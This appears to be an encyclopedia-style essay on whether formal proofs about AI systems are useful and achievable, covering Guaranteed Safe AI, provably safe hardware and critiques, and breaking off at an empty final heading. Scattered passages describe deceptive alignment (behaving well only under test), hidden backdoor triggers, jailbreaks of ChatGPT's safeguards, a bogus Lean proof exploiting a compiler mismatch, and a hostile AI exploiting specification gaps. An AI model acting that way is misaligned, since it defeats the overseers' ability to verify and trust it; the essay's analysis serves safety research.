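# Formal Proofs About AI Systems: The Dispute over Whether They Would Be Useful and Whether They Can Be Produced

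## What a formal proof about an AI system establishes

In formal verification, a branch of computer science, engineers describe a system mathematically and then prove that it has a stated property in every case the description allows. The computer scientist Jeannette Wing notes in *Trustworthy AI* (2020) that Intel, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon all use it on hardware or software. Some AI safety researchers want machine-checkable proofs that powerful AI systems will not do certain harmful things. Others think that such proofs cannot be produced, that they would protect nobody, or both. A proof of this kind would establish something narrower than the word "proof" suggests in ordinary speech.

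### Proofs, models and specifications

A formal proof is a derivation in a fully specified logical language, in which every step follows from earlier ones by a rule simple enough for a program to check. People, and lately AI systems, write such proofs in a proof assistant, which is software that supplies the language and checks each step. Lean is a widely used example. A proof assistant rejects any proof with gaps, even the small ones that a reader of an ordinary mathematics paper would fill in by judgment.

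Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib, and proved in Lean that compressing and then decompressing any data under one gigabyte returns the original. Testing a million files would show only that those files come back intact, while the theorem covers every possible file under that size. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (2026) draws the same contrast. It describes a campaign that found no previously unknown memory-safety holes in that library, and presents the guarantee for all inputs within scope as the main result.

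To state a theorem at all, someone has to write down what the system is and what it should do. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, list three inputs to a verification: a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property to prove. The verifier answers yes or no, and a "no" typically comes with a counterexample. Wing writes the task as

$$E, M \models P$$

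where $M$ is the system, $E$ its environment and $P$ the property. The line reads: in every case that $E$ and $M$ allow, $P$ holds. $P$ is the *specification*, the mathematical statement of what the system must or must not do. When the proof concerns a system's effects on its surroundings, $E$ is the *world model*, the mathematical description of those surroundings.

Everything to the left of the $\models$ is an assumption, so the proof shows only that if the model describes the system and its surroundings, then the specification holds. The proof cannot establish whether the model does describe them, because that is a claim about physical things and the proof contains only symbols. It also cannot establish whether $P$ is what anyone wanted. Wing acknowledges both points, noting that the verifier has to assume that $E$ and $P$ are correct.

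### A water tank

A tank is 10 m deep. Water enters through a valve, and a controller reads the level once per step. The engineers assume that the inflow raises the level by at most 2 m per step. The controller closes the valve whenever the level is above 7 m, and a closed valve lets nothing in. The specification is that the level never exceeds 10 m.

Write $h_t$ for the level at step $t$, and suppose the tank starts at 9 m or lower.

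- If $h_t \le 7$, the valve is open, and $h_{t+1} \le 7 + 2 = 9$.
- If $h_t > 7$, the valve is shut, and $h_{t+1} \le h_t \le 9$.

Either way, the next level is at most 9 m. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the level never passes 9 m, which completes the proof.

Now a storm raises the real inflow to 4 m per step. Starting from 7 m with the valve open, the level can reach 11 m, a meter over the rim. The proof is still valid, but it applies only to a tank with an inflow of at most 2 m per step.

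The engineers could have assumed a maximum inflow of 5 m per step instead. With a closing threshold of $c$ and an assumed maximum inflow of $a$, the same argument bounds the level by $c + a$, so the valve must close above $10 - a$, which is now 5 m. The new model allows everything the real tank can do, including its behavior in the storm, as well as things the real tank can't do. Such a model is called a *sound overapproximation*, and anything the engineers prove about it is also true of the real tank.

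They pay for this in capacity. On ordinary days, with an inflow of 2 m, the level never gets past 7 m, where the first controller would have let it reach 9. More caution makes it worse: at an assumed 10 m per step the valve may open only when the tank is empty, and beyond that no threshold works at all. (For a car in rush-hour traffic, Seshia and colleagues expect overapproximation to produce so many false alarms that verification becomes useless in practice.)

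An easier remedy is a *runtime monitor*, a program that watches the deployed system and triggers a fallback when observations depart from the model. Seshia and colleagues recommend looking for assumptions that the system can check efficiently while it runs. For the tank, a monitor could cut the supply whenever the water rises more than the assumed 2 m in one step. But a gauge inside the tank registers a 4 m step only after it has happened, when the tank may already have overflowed, so the monitor needs a flow meter far enough upstream to cut the supply in time.

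### Three things a proof can be about

Suppose that a neural network now runs the valve. "Prove that the AI is safe" could mean at least three different things.

It could mean a proof about the trained network, which is a mathematical function from inputs to outputs. One might prove that for every reading above 7 m the output is "close". This theorem covers only the network's inputs and outputs, not the water, so it cannot rule out an overflow. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) makes the general point that without a world model one can verify relations between inputs and outputs, but people often care about outcomes. For a network that takes in photographs, even the inputs are hard to specify. Wing asks which inputs the "for all" should cover, since a network is meant to work on the kinds of data the real world produces and nobody wants to prove a property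 for arbitrary data.

A second option is to prove things about the network's proposed actions, relative to a world model, rather than about the network itself. The network suggests a command, a separate program called the *verifier* checks whether that command could take the modeled tank past 10 m, and only commands that pass go to the valve. The network can remain opaque. Guaranteed Safe AI (GSAI), the family of approaches that Dalrymple and colleagues named, would typically work this way. They think an understandable world model may be easier to build than an understandable network, much as the rules of chess are simpler than a program that plays chess well. For the tank, the assurance depends on the accuracy of the 2 m figure.

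The third kind of proof is about the software and hardware around the AI. Engineers might prove that the network's commands reach the motor only through the verifier, or that no malformed message can crash the controller. The modeling is much more reliable here than for the AI itself. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) attributes this to the fact that traditional software is correct relative to a fixed and known machine model, whereas AI systems operate in environments that their designers know only in part. It cites as a success seL4, an operating-system kernel that researchers checked mathematically against a formal specification. A proof like this can establish that an intruder can't reach the valve, but not that the network's own commands are sensible.

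### Can anyone produce the proof?

*Tractability* is the question of whether people can produce a proof for a realistic system with the time, skill and computing power they have. Producing one involves four tasks, and progress on one task may not help with the others.

**Modeling.** A model of the tank needs one number for its state and one for its inflow. Seshia and colleagues doubt that anyone can list all the variables that matter for a self-driving car in a city. A trained network's parameters are already a complete mathematical description of it, but the size of that description is a problem.

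Seshia and colleagues advise specifying the behavior of the whole self-driving car and leaving its vision module unspecified, because "keeps a minimum distance from every object" is straightforward to write down formally, while nobody has a formula for "recognizes a human being". Even a specification that can be written down can be wrong. For example, if the specification for a water tank requires only that it never overflow, a tank with its valve welded shut satisfies it but can't supply any water.

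*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) reports a case from security software that AI coding agents wrote and proved. One routine in the cryptographic scheme FrodoKEM packed two bits into each coefficient, which is correct for the smallest version of the scheme but wrong for the larger ones. Every proof obligation was still proved, and only a comparison with known correct answers for the larger versions exposed the error. A specification can also be made wrong deliberately: *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) warns that an organization whose code fails a proof may be tempted to weaken the specification until the code passes, instead of fixing the code.

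**Finding the proof** is the task that AI has visibly changed. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that an internal model had formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who had been working on his own formalization, congratulated the company in Xena's *FLT* (2026). The proof is 13 million lines long, but nobody needs to read them all, because of the fourth task.

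Checking a proof is far easier than finding one. Dalrymple and colleagues compare checking to confirming that an object is a needle, and finding to searching the haystack for one. They estimate that a simple checker takes a few hundred lines of human-written code. Checking still requires care, however. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), which the security firm Trail of Bits published a few days after Anthropic's announcement, gives a tiny bogus proof of the same theorem, Fermat's Last Theorem, that Lean had marked as correct.

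The false proof used a function that extracts part of a string. For one extremely large position, Lean's logical definition of the function gives the empty string, while the compiled code returns the entire original string. Together, these results make it possible to prove in Lean that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and any statement follows from that contradiction. The bug was outside Lean's kernel, the small core that checks each step. The proof relied on a feature that requires trusting the compiler as well, and a standard Lean command reveals this extra assumption.

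Lean's reference manual recommends that in high-risk cases, such as "unaligned AI", users write the theorem statement themselves and have a separate tool replay the proof and confirm that it proves that statement. This reduces what one has to trust but does not eliminate it. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), a project in which AI agents build verified checkers, still lists a proof assistant's kernel and two compilers among the components it takes on trust. Mature commercial tools have also had soundness errors, meaning wrong "yes" answers. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes such errors in checkers that chip companies rely on to sign off hardware designs.

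### Would the proof help?

*Utility* is how much safer people would be if the proof existed. Four questions decide it:

1. Are the premises true?
2. Which threats does the proof cover?
3. Does the verified system compete with unverified ones?
4. Can outsiders rely on the proof?

A verified program can still be vulnerable because the proof rests on a false premise or because the threat lies outside what the proof covers. The lean-zip library is an unusually clear example of both. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how an AI agent attacked the library by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of mutated inputs until something breaks. In 105 million runs, the agent found no memory vulnerability in the verified code. It did find one in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program depends on and that the proof assumes to be correct.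 It also found that a 156-byte file claiming to hold several exabytes would crash the archive parser, which nobody had proved anything about. The result is rather good for verification, since the proved part held up, but attackers can still target the parts that were not proved.

Some premises will never be formally proved, so the people who use them have to support them with ordinary evidence. For example, *SWE-Proof* (2026), which has language models repair real software with machine-checked proofs, relies on test runs, fuzzing and hostile audits to show that the verified code corresponds to the code that runs.

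On the third question, the tank with the 5 m threshold is at a disadvantage against a neighbor's tank that fills to 9 m, at least until the storm. Dalrymple and colleagues call this kind of disadvantage a "safety tax". They argue that much of it arises only once, because later systems could reuse the same specifications and verification tools.

They are also optimistic that outsiders could check such a proof. A regulator who distrusts the builder can run the checker herself, and they compare this to the inspections that made nuclear treaties possible. She would still need some other way to know that the inflow stays under 2 m and that the valve on the tank is the valve in the model, because the checker can't confirm either.

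### "It cannot be done" and "it would not help"

Whether a proof would be useful and whether it can be produced are separate questions. The first tank proof took only two lines, but it was useless in the storm. A proof that a chatbot never gives harmful advice would be very useful, but nobody knows how to state the theorem. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that whether advice is harmful depends in complicated ways on diverse facts about the world, and that people disagree about the edge cases.

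Evidence for one claim therefore often has no bearing on the other. Thirteen million lines of Lean are strong evidence that AI can find long proofs, but they don't show whether a premise about the weather at the tank is true. The bug in Lean's runtime undermined a premise without making any proof harder to find.

Whether a formal proof about an AI system would be useful and whether it can be produced both depend on the choice of premises. Assuming more or specifying less tends to make a proof easier to produce but less useful. The more serious objection to feasibility is that nobody can produce a proof that has true premises and covers the threats that matter. A critic who says "it cannot be done" on these grounds can still accept that some things can be proved.

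Both claims also shift with the strength of the guarantee. "The tank never overflows, whatever the weather" is a different target from "the tank will probably not overflow in the next six weeks". Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers on a scale from 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to 10, and from level 9 they ask for a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, relative to the world model. They also give a simple way to carry doubt about the model into the conclusion. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each of $n$ steps, then a system with a valid proof meets its specification in the real world with probability at least

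$$(1-\epsilon)^n.$$

Suppose the tank's controller runs once an hour for 1,000 hours, about six weeks. If the chance that the inflow exceeds 2 m is one in a thousand each hour, the formula guarantees only about a 37 percent chance that the tank stays safe throughout. If it is one in a million, the formula guarantees 99.9 percent. Both figures are lower bounds, since a surge does no harm when the tank is nearly empty. The two-line proof about the valve is the same in both cases. Only $\epsilon$, the hourly chance of excess inflow, differs, and the engineers have to get it from rainfall records.

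## The case that proofs are necessary and achievable

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) makes the most ambitious case for proofs. Max Tegmark, a physicist, and Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, argue that people can be sure of controlling artificial general intelligence (AGI) only if it comes with machine-checked proofs that it meets human requirements. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly every intellectual task. A year later, both co-wrote the more cautious GSAI paper with 15 others. It accepts a bound on the probability of harm where nobody can prove that harm is impossible.

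### Machines that run only proven code

Tegmark and Omohundro build on proof-carrying code, an idea from the computer scientist George Necula's 1998 thesis. Such a program carries a formal proof that running it will satisfy a stated specification. Early applications were modest, such as proving that a program never mistakes one type of data for another. Tegmark and Omohundro want entire AI systems to carry such proofs.

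Someone has to discover an algorithm, write the specification, write code that meets it, and prove that the code does. Tegmark and Omohundro would hand everything to AI except the specification, which people would write with AI help. They expect the finished program to be conventional software running algorithms that neural networks discovered, rather than a neural network itself, because the inner workings of language models look too messy to verify. The proof would therefore be about the AI itself, but that AI would be built very differently from today's.

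Proven software does not protect people from others who run unproven software. Tegmark and Omohundro recall that the weights of a Meta language model leaked within a week of researchers getting access, and that an anonymous hacker turned another open model into "Chaos-GPT" and gave it the goal of destroying humanity. They therefore want hardware that will not run any program without a valid proof. The chip's operating system would record which programs it had checked, so it would need to check each one only once.

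They extend the idea to drones, robots and laboratory equipment through "provable contracts", in which secure hardware checks formal conditions before the device acts. Some of these conditions are simple and don't require a definition of harm. For example, a chip could stop working after a set date or outside a permitted region. It could also need a steady supply of short-lived cryptographic tokens, so that a regulator could shut down every AI system that depends on such chips by no longer issuing tokens.

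The paper's slogan is that "no matter how superintelligent an AI is, it can't do what's provably impossible". This is true, but a proof of impossibility depends on its premises. No intelligence can make the water tank overflow while the inflow stays under 2 m per step and the valve works as modeled. An intelligent adversary would instead violate a premise, for example by adding a second pipe.

Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have defeated formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of their hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro would address this problem by extending the proofs to the hardware. They want formal models of the chip and the attacker, plus sensors that detect tampering and trigger the deletion of secret keys. They list much of this as open research problems, including a proof that the sensors would detect every physically possible attack.

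The argument also depends on an assumption from cryptography. Many provable contracts would rely on digital signatures, which an attacker could forge by guessing the secret key, so "impossible" here means "astronomically unlikely". Nobody has proved that forging a signature is hard. Cryptographers assume that certain functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse, and they base their proofs on that assumption. Decades of failed attacks support it, but those attacks came from human mathematicians, and a superintelligence might succeed where they failed.

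The plan also depends on nearly everyone adopting it. Tegmark and Omohundro want governments to require proof-checking from every provider of sufficiently powerful hardware. Chips already in circulation don't check proofs, so the plan would protect against misuse only once those chips were too few or too weak to matter.

### World model, specification and verifier

GSAI, by contrast, lets the AI remain an opaque network. Dalrymple and colleagues define a GSAI system as four objects,

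$$\langle \pi, m, \psi, V_\psi \rangle.$$

- $\pi$ is the *policy*, which turns the history of observations and actions into probabilities for the next action.
- $m$ is the world model. Given a state and an action, it returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next.
- $\psi$ is the specification, which assigns each pair of policy and world model a number from 0 to 1.
- $V_\psi$ is the verifier, which computes or estimates that number and returns a set of possible values.

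The system qualifies if the verifier's output lies within a range that people have declared acceptable. For the tank, $\psi$ could be the probability that the water stays below 10 m for six weeks. If the town requires a probability of at least 0.99 and the verifier returns the interval from 0.999 to 1, the controller qualifies.

The world model returns a *set* of distributions because engineers can be ignorant in two ways. With good rainfall records, they can put a probability on each inflow. If they know only that the inflow is between 0 and 2 m, the model includes every distribution on that range, and the guarantee has to hold for all of them. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modeling people the same way, by allowing a range of behavior and verifying the system against all of it.

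They also require that a system be able to satisfy its specification completely, at least in principle, so that it has no reason to do more once it has. The specification could be "keep the water below 10 m", for example, but not "make as much money as possible".

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
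|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions are implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Learned black-box simulator | Judgments of a pool of people | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Learned generator of causal models, tested against human-made ones | Plain language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standardized tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Handwritten formal rules for limited properties | Tests with randomized content |
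| 4 | Models with a proof that they soundly abstract the laws of physics | Formal logic, with neural networks linking some concepts to the world | Fuzzing from outside |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | AI-written parts, all audited by people | Fuzzing that also uses internal states |
| 6 | | Handwritten formal rules for comprehensive properties | Sampling that would cover every input if it ran forever |
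| 7 | | Everything people might want, in all contexts | The same, searching likely trouble spots first |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known bound on what a finite run leaves uncovered |
| 9 | | | Sound upper bound on the probability of failure, including proofs that it is zero |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

They write that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. The fuzzing of lean-zip belongs around level 4 or 5, because its 105 million runs came with no numerical estimate of what they had missed.

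The top level for world models uses no world model. A specification can hold in every possible world only if it concerns the system's own behavior, such as "never send 'open' when the gauge reads above 7 m". "The tank never overflows" can't reach this level because it depends on the inflow. The most secure kind of premise is therefore available only for narrower properties. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest mixing levels within a system, with strict models for sensors and looser ones for social phenomena, but the conclusion is only as secure as its weakest premise. For example, a level 9 verifier combined with a level 1 world model gives a sound bound only on what happens in a simulator.

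They also suggest authorizing a system for a limited period and verifying it again before renewal. If the chance of excess inflow is one in a thousand each hour, the guarantee rises from 37 percent for six weeks to nearly 98 percent for a single day. Renewal helps only if the operators learn something each time, for example from a weather forecast. If they just renew the authorization every morning, the daily figures multiply back to 37 percent over six weeks.

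Wider research agendas now include this approach. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists "guaranteed safety by design" as a research area and cites Dalrymple and colleagues, though it notes that formally guaranteed world models are still hard to build.

### Why proponents think testing is not enough

Suppose that all of this could be built. Would it make anyone safer than thorough testing would? Proponents say yes, mainly because of adversaries.

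Ordinary testing measures how often a system fails on typical inputs. Dalrymple and colleagues write that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, it probably fails less than once per million miles in the same conditions. (This is a little generous, since a car that fails once per million miles on average would pass the test 37 percent of the time.) But an attacker picks atypical inputs. If a network had a hidden harmful response to a single 64-bit trigger, trying every possible trigger at a billion tests per second would take nearly 600 years, while the person who planted it would need one attempt. Dalrymple and colleagues cite research on backdoors that are cryptographically hard to detect without the trigger. They also note that users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, even though it had been evaluated for months beforehand.

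In *Provably Safe AI*, a talk on the same proposal, Tegmark argues that "trying is not enough" against a superintelligent adversary. Better tests help only while the testers search for flaws at least as well as the attacker does. A theorem about all inputs rules out any flaw within its scope, however capable the attacker is.

Goldhaber and Omohundro (2024), in *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects*, apply this to infrastructure. They argue that cybersecurity and physical security barely hold off human attackers today, and that those attackers will soon have powerful AI. The proofs they have in mind here are mostly about power grids, communication networks and chips, and would be useful even if nobody proved anything about an AI.

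The AI itself could also be the adversary. A system that can distinguish a test from real use could behave well only during the test, which researchers call *deceptive alignment*. Dalrymple and colleagues think evaluations will struggle to rule this out because testers must assume that test inputs resemble real ones. A proof for all inputs covers both testing and real use, and it doesn't depend on observed behavior. This seems to me the strongest argument that proofs would be useful, although it applies only to behavior that the specification forbids.

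A clean test result is some evidence of safety if the tests would probably have found the flaw, so Tegmark and Omohundro overstate the point when they write that absence of evidence of risk isn't evidence of its absence. But it is weak evidence that a much better searcher would also find nothing. Dalrymple and colleagues are more moderate. They want evaluations and proofs developed side by side, with the easier methods in use until the stronger ones are ready.

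Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that proofs are useful because outsiders can check a certificate without trusting whoever produced it. The developer has to state every assumption behind the certificate, they add, so a regulator or the public can challenge any they find unacceptable. They compare this with civil engineering, reporting that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade and that deeper theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4 percent per decade. The comparison supports quantitative engineering models more than it supports formal proof, since bridge builders relied on calculations and safety margins rather than machine-checked theorems.

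### Why an untrusted AI could supply the proof

The main argument that proofs about AI systems are achievable is that proofs are much easier to check than to find. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with length, but Tegmark and Omohundro cite a checker for the proof language Metamath that runs in time proportional to the length of the proof.

This allows a division of labor between people and an AI they don't trust:

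1. People write a specification.
2. The AI returns a program and a proof that the program meets the specification.
3. A small checker, which people wrote and understand, accepts or rejects the proof.
4. Only accepted programs run.

A sound checker rejects an invalid proof whoever wrote it, so a proof it accepts establishes the specified property even if the AI is deceptive or the proof is far too long for anyone to read. The same procedure works for single actions, with the AI supplying a proof for each valve setting it proposes.

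However, the AI still chooses among all the programs that meet the specification. A hostile AI would pick the program that does the most damage in ways the specification doesn't mention. For the tank, that could be a controller that never opens the valve, which passes for the same reason as the welded one. Easy checking removes the need to trust the AI's proof, but gaps in the specification become more dangerous than they would be with a well-meaning engineer.

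Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to get good at finding proofs, as it did at chess and Go, partly by splitting each proof into pieces. If a proof needs 40 yes-or-no choices, a blind search has up to $2^{40}$ candidates to check, about a trillion. Knowing a correct halfway point splits this into two searches of $2^{20}$ candidates each, about two million in all. The saving depends on finding a good halfway point, which takes mathematical insight.

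Dalrymple and colleagues add that a proof-finding AI could be relatively safe to train. It would learn mathematics and computer science, interact only with a theorem prover, and have little knowledge of the outside world. They think this would limit its potential to seek power.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

A common objection is that computer science has shown proofs about AI systems to be impossible. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve the *halting problem*, which is to determine correctly, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. Rice's theorem extends this result to any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has such a property.

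No safety tester can tell, for every controller, whether it would ever open the tank's valve at a level above 7 m. For any program $P$, we could build a controller that first runs $P$ and then, if $P$ stops, opens the valve at 8 m. This controller is unsafe exactly when $P$ stops, so the tester would have to solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

Omohundro replies that nobody needs to verify arbitrary software, because engineers can design their systems to be verifiable. This answers the objection from Rice's theorem, which rules out a method that gives the right answer for *every* program but allows proofs about particular programs, such as seL4. A chip that requires a proof can also work without deciding whether a program is safe, because it only has to check whether a finite string is a valid proof, which a simple program can always do. The chip will reject some safe programs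 because they arrive without a proof.

Programmers can make a system easier to verify by giving up some freedom in how they design it. They can put a fixed limit on every loop, so that the program always stops. They can also divide the system into components, prove a small claim about each, and combine the claims into a proof about the whole. For a self-driving car, Dalrymple and colleagues propose a backup system that has a smaller core specification and takes over when the car leaves the conditions its designers modeled.

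*On Controllability of AI* (2020) collects statements of a different doubt, including one researcher's intuition that proving anything non-trivial about extremely complex systems is most likely impossible. No theorem supports this, and complex systems with a regular structure are a counterexample. But it does raise the question of whether any system designed for verification can do what people want from advanced AI, and Omohundro's reply doesn't answer it. His reply also covers only what engineers can design, and they can't redesign the people, weather and old equipment that the system will encounter.

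### Gödel's completeness theorem

Tegmark and Omohundro also have an argument of principle on their own side. It relies on the completeness theorem, which the logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1929. The theorem is about first-order logic, the standard formal logic of "and", "not" and "for every". If a statement $\varphi$ is true in every mathematical structure that satisfies a set of axioms $T$, then a finite formal proof leads from $T$ to $\varphi$:

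$$T \models \varphi \;\Rightarrow\; T \vdash \varphi.$$

Equivalently, if $\varphi$ has no proof from $T$, then some structure satisfies all the axioms of $T$ but violates $\varphi$. Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that, because computers have finitely many states, any safety property that has no proof can be violated. They argue that a sufficiently powerful AGI may well find a way to violate it, so humanity needs technology for which a safety proof exists.

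The completeness theorem has no bearing on whether the axioms are true, so it would not have helped the tank in the storm. It also doesn't guarantee that every truth about a program has a proof. Consider a controller that searches through all possible proofs from ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and floods the tank if it ever derives a contradiction. If ZFC is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe, the search never succeeds and the tank is safe. But by Gödel's later incompleteness theorem, ZFC cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent, so it cannot prove that this controller is safe. The completeness theorem then implies that some structure satisfying ZFC has the controller flood the tank, but at a step whose number is larger than every ordinary whole number. An attacker could never reach that step, so a missing proof does not always indicate a real flaw.

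Tegmark and Omohundro's remark about finitely many states closes this gap for an isolated machine, because a real controller would run out of memory. One could in principle list every state the machine can reach. If the list contains an unsafe state, that is an attack, and if it doesn't, the list is a proof. This reasoning doesn't rely on Gödel, but the list could be too long to produce, since a machine with one gigabyte of memory has $2^{8{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ possible states, a number with about 2.4 billion digits.

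Much shorter proofs often exist. The two-line proof about the tank, for example, covers infinitely many water levels. But the completeness theorem puts no limit on a proof's length, and no computable formula can give an upper limit on the length of a statement's shortest proof. With such a formula, a computer could try every string up to that limit and determine whether the statement has a proof, which would be enough to solve the halting problem.

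The attacker faces the same difficulty, because a flaw can exist and still be too hard to find, like a secret key that would take billions of years to guess. Some systems have neither a usable proof nor a usable attack, and today's digital signatures appear to be among them. The completeness theorem doesn't imply that an AGI would break every such system.

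## The case that proofs are out of reach or would not help

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the GSAI paper, wrote *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) to answer objections she kept encountering. She regards two critiques as the most substantive: a 2024 essay by Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Both critics object to what people claim for formal verification in AI safety, not to the method itself. Dickson thinks it has made critical software safer for decades, and Hatfield-Dodds says he quite likes it.

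### Dickson's five limitations

Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that provably safe AGI would soon be technically feasible. Dickson replies that formal verification won't give strong guarantees against the major AI threats in the near term, and he lists five limitations. The right-hand column of the table, which is not Dickson's, shows whether each limitation is a doubt about tractability, utility or both.

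| Limitation | Dickson's reason | Doubt about |
|---|---|---|
| No strong guarantees about how AI behaves in the physical world; at best, guarantees about rough approximations over short periods | Proofs apply to symbols, and models of the world are approximate | Both |
| No strong guarantees against threats that are hard to model, which include most or all of the worst ones | These threats involve human bodies, minds and societies | Tractability |
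| No adequate data on starting conditions for most threats | Nobody can measure a body or a brain in enough detail | Tractability |
| No major help from AI before superintelligence, if it comes at all | The hardest work is modeling and specification, where AI has helped least | Tractability |
| No proof about a deployed system without intensive, continuous physical inspection | The machine in the proof may not be the machine in the room | Utility |

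Most of this argument concerns tractability, specifically modeling. Dickson grants that AI will probably help find proofs. The limitation on physical behavior concerns both tractability and usefulness. He allows that someone might prove something about a rough model, but such a proof may be of little use, as the first tank proof was in the storm.

### "If they were practical, they would exist"

Companies sell DNA synthesizers without a proof that the machines can't make smallpox, and drones fly without a proof that they can't crash. Dickson points out that such proofs would be worth a lot of money even if nobody were worried about AI. He argues that if they were remotely practical, several examples would come to mind, but he can't think of any.

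This argument that the proofs are hard to produce assumes they would be useful. If they were of little use, nobody would have bothered to produce them, so their absence would not be evidence that they are hard.

Omohundro disputes that premise. He thinks companies rarely verify software because testing is good enough when they can fix errors later and skilled attackers are rare. On this view, proofs have not been worth their cost so far, but AI will change both the threat and the cost. This explanation is plausible for ordinary software but less so for aircraft, where one fault can kill hundreds of people and manufacturers already spend heavily on safety.

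Aviation does have an example, though, in the formal verification of ACAS X that Jean-Baptiste Jeannin published in 2015. ACAS X helps aircraft avoid collisions in the air. A reader of Dickson's essay offered the work as a counterexample, adding that the US Federal Aviation Administration now deploys the system. Another reader read the paper and found that the proof covers only part of the problem. It assumes that the planes respond correctly to commands and have no mechanical faults, and the researchers used simulations to analyze many of the issues the proof work had uncovered.

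Proofs about moving physical objects exist, but like the tank proof, they rest on premises about the world. Dickson's claim that no engineered system has a proof of good physical behavior is correct only for proofs without such premises. The evidence supports only the weaker conclusion that proofs with them have been expensive and rare.

### A verified lander and an unverified landing

Dickson's main example of successful verification is the computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory checked its design with PropCheck, a tool that explores every state the design can reach. The check guaranteed that the design had no bugs for any permitted input, but it did not cover the descent, the weather or a defective transistor in the computer.

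About half of all Mars missions have failed. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20 percent of the total failure risk to two kinds of software fault. If verification removed all of that risk and no other, the failure rate would drop from 50 percent to 40 percent. That is a good improvement for one engineering method, and Dickson agrees that the verification was worthwhile, but he argues that it should not be mistaken for a guarantee that the rover will land.

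The figure of one fifth doesn't carry over directly to AI, because the hazards on Mars weren't deliberate attacks. An attacker who can't get in through the software can turn to the hardware or the staff, so verified software might reduce the total risk by much less than a fifth. But if an attacker can reach a system only through its software, verification would leave no way in, and it could reduce the risk by more than it did on Mars.

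A reader made a similar point about the container ship that lost power and destroyed the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore in 2024. For a ship to stay safe, engineers must design it well, managers must approve the design without cutting safety features, shipbuilders must follow it, the operator must obey the maintenance manual, and nothing unforeseen must happen. The reader thought that proofs help mainly with the design, and doubted that the design was at fault. Omohundro answered that robots will soon do much of the physical work and that every machine will have a detailed digital model, so formal rules could govern manufacture and maintenance too. This would extend the proof to more steps, but it would also add premises, such as that a robot's report of a tightened bolt is true.

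### Hatfield-Dodds's objections

Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a software-testing library that searches for inputs on which a stated property fails. He says that about a million developers use it. He wants formal verification in the portfolio of safety research, but he thinks many papers overclaim, and he makes five arguments:

- Networks with even a few billion parameters are far too large for verification tools. (Tractability.)
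- A proof relative to a world model moves the problem instead of solving it, because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. (Both.)
- Checking formally that a DNA sequence is safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. (Tractability.)
- AI that only writes verified software won't outperform machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, so people will keep using the unverified kind. (Utility.)
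- An AI that serves only as a tool won't stay one, because anyone can ask it which action to take next and run the answers in a loop. (Utility.)

Ammann largely agrees about the size of networks, but replies that GSAI doesn't try to prove things about large networks. On DNA, Omohundro says that he and Tegmark had in mind a list of permitted sequences, perhaps from a biosafety board, and a proof that the machine will make nothing else. He says they never proposed an automatic judge of biological safety. Their version is much more tractable, because people decide which sequences are safe and the proof covers only the machine. Still, Hatfield-Dodds had reason to read the proposal as he did, since the 2023 paper describes an AI that would not synthesize designs "unless they were provably safe for humans."

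If people have to defend the world model with ordinary evidence anyway, he would rather they did threat modeling directly, by listing what they are worried about and explaining why each thing would or wouldn't be a problem. He is comparing the usefulness of proofs with that of other uses of the same effort, so he could be right even if every proposed proof were possible.

He seems to be right about the water tank. An hour spent asking what could go wrong would probably turn up the storm and the second pipe, which no amount of work on the two-line proof would reveal. But threat modeling doesn't establish that a design handles every threat on the list. When a controller has thousands of possible paths through its code, a person can easily miss the one that opens the valve at 8 m, whereas a proof has to cover them all. His advice is best when most of the uncertainty is in the premises, and weaker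 when it is in a long chain of reasoning from them to the conclusion.

Ammann replies that any strategy for making AI safe relies on beliefs about the real world that could be wrong. She doesn't think GSAI clearly needs more of these beliefs, or more contentious ones, than other approaches do, and she says it has the advantage that they are written down where people can inspect them. This is a good answer to anyone who rejects GSAI merely because its world model might be mistaken, but a weaker one to Hatfield-Dodds, because threat modeling also puts assumptions in writing, and with less effort. A formal proof adds a mechanical check that the conclusion depends only on the listed assumptions.

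Hatfield-Dodds had earlier turned down an offer to co-author the GSAI paper because he found it uncritical of formal verification and too dismissive of other approaches, as he explained in the discussion under Goldhaber and Omohundro's *Provably Safe AI*. He also argued that safety is a property of a whole system, including the people and institutions around the technology. As an exercise, he asked readers to imagine a world model and a specification for a biology lab that would block unsafe outcomes without blocking legitimate research on biological risks.

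### Yudkowsky and Soares

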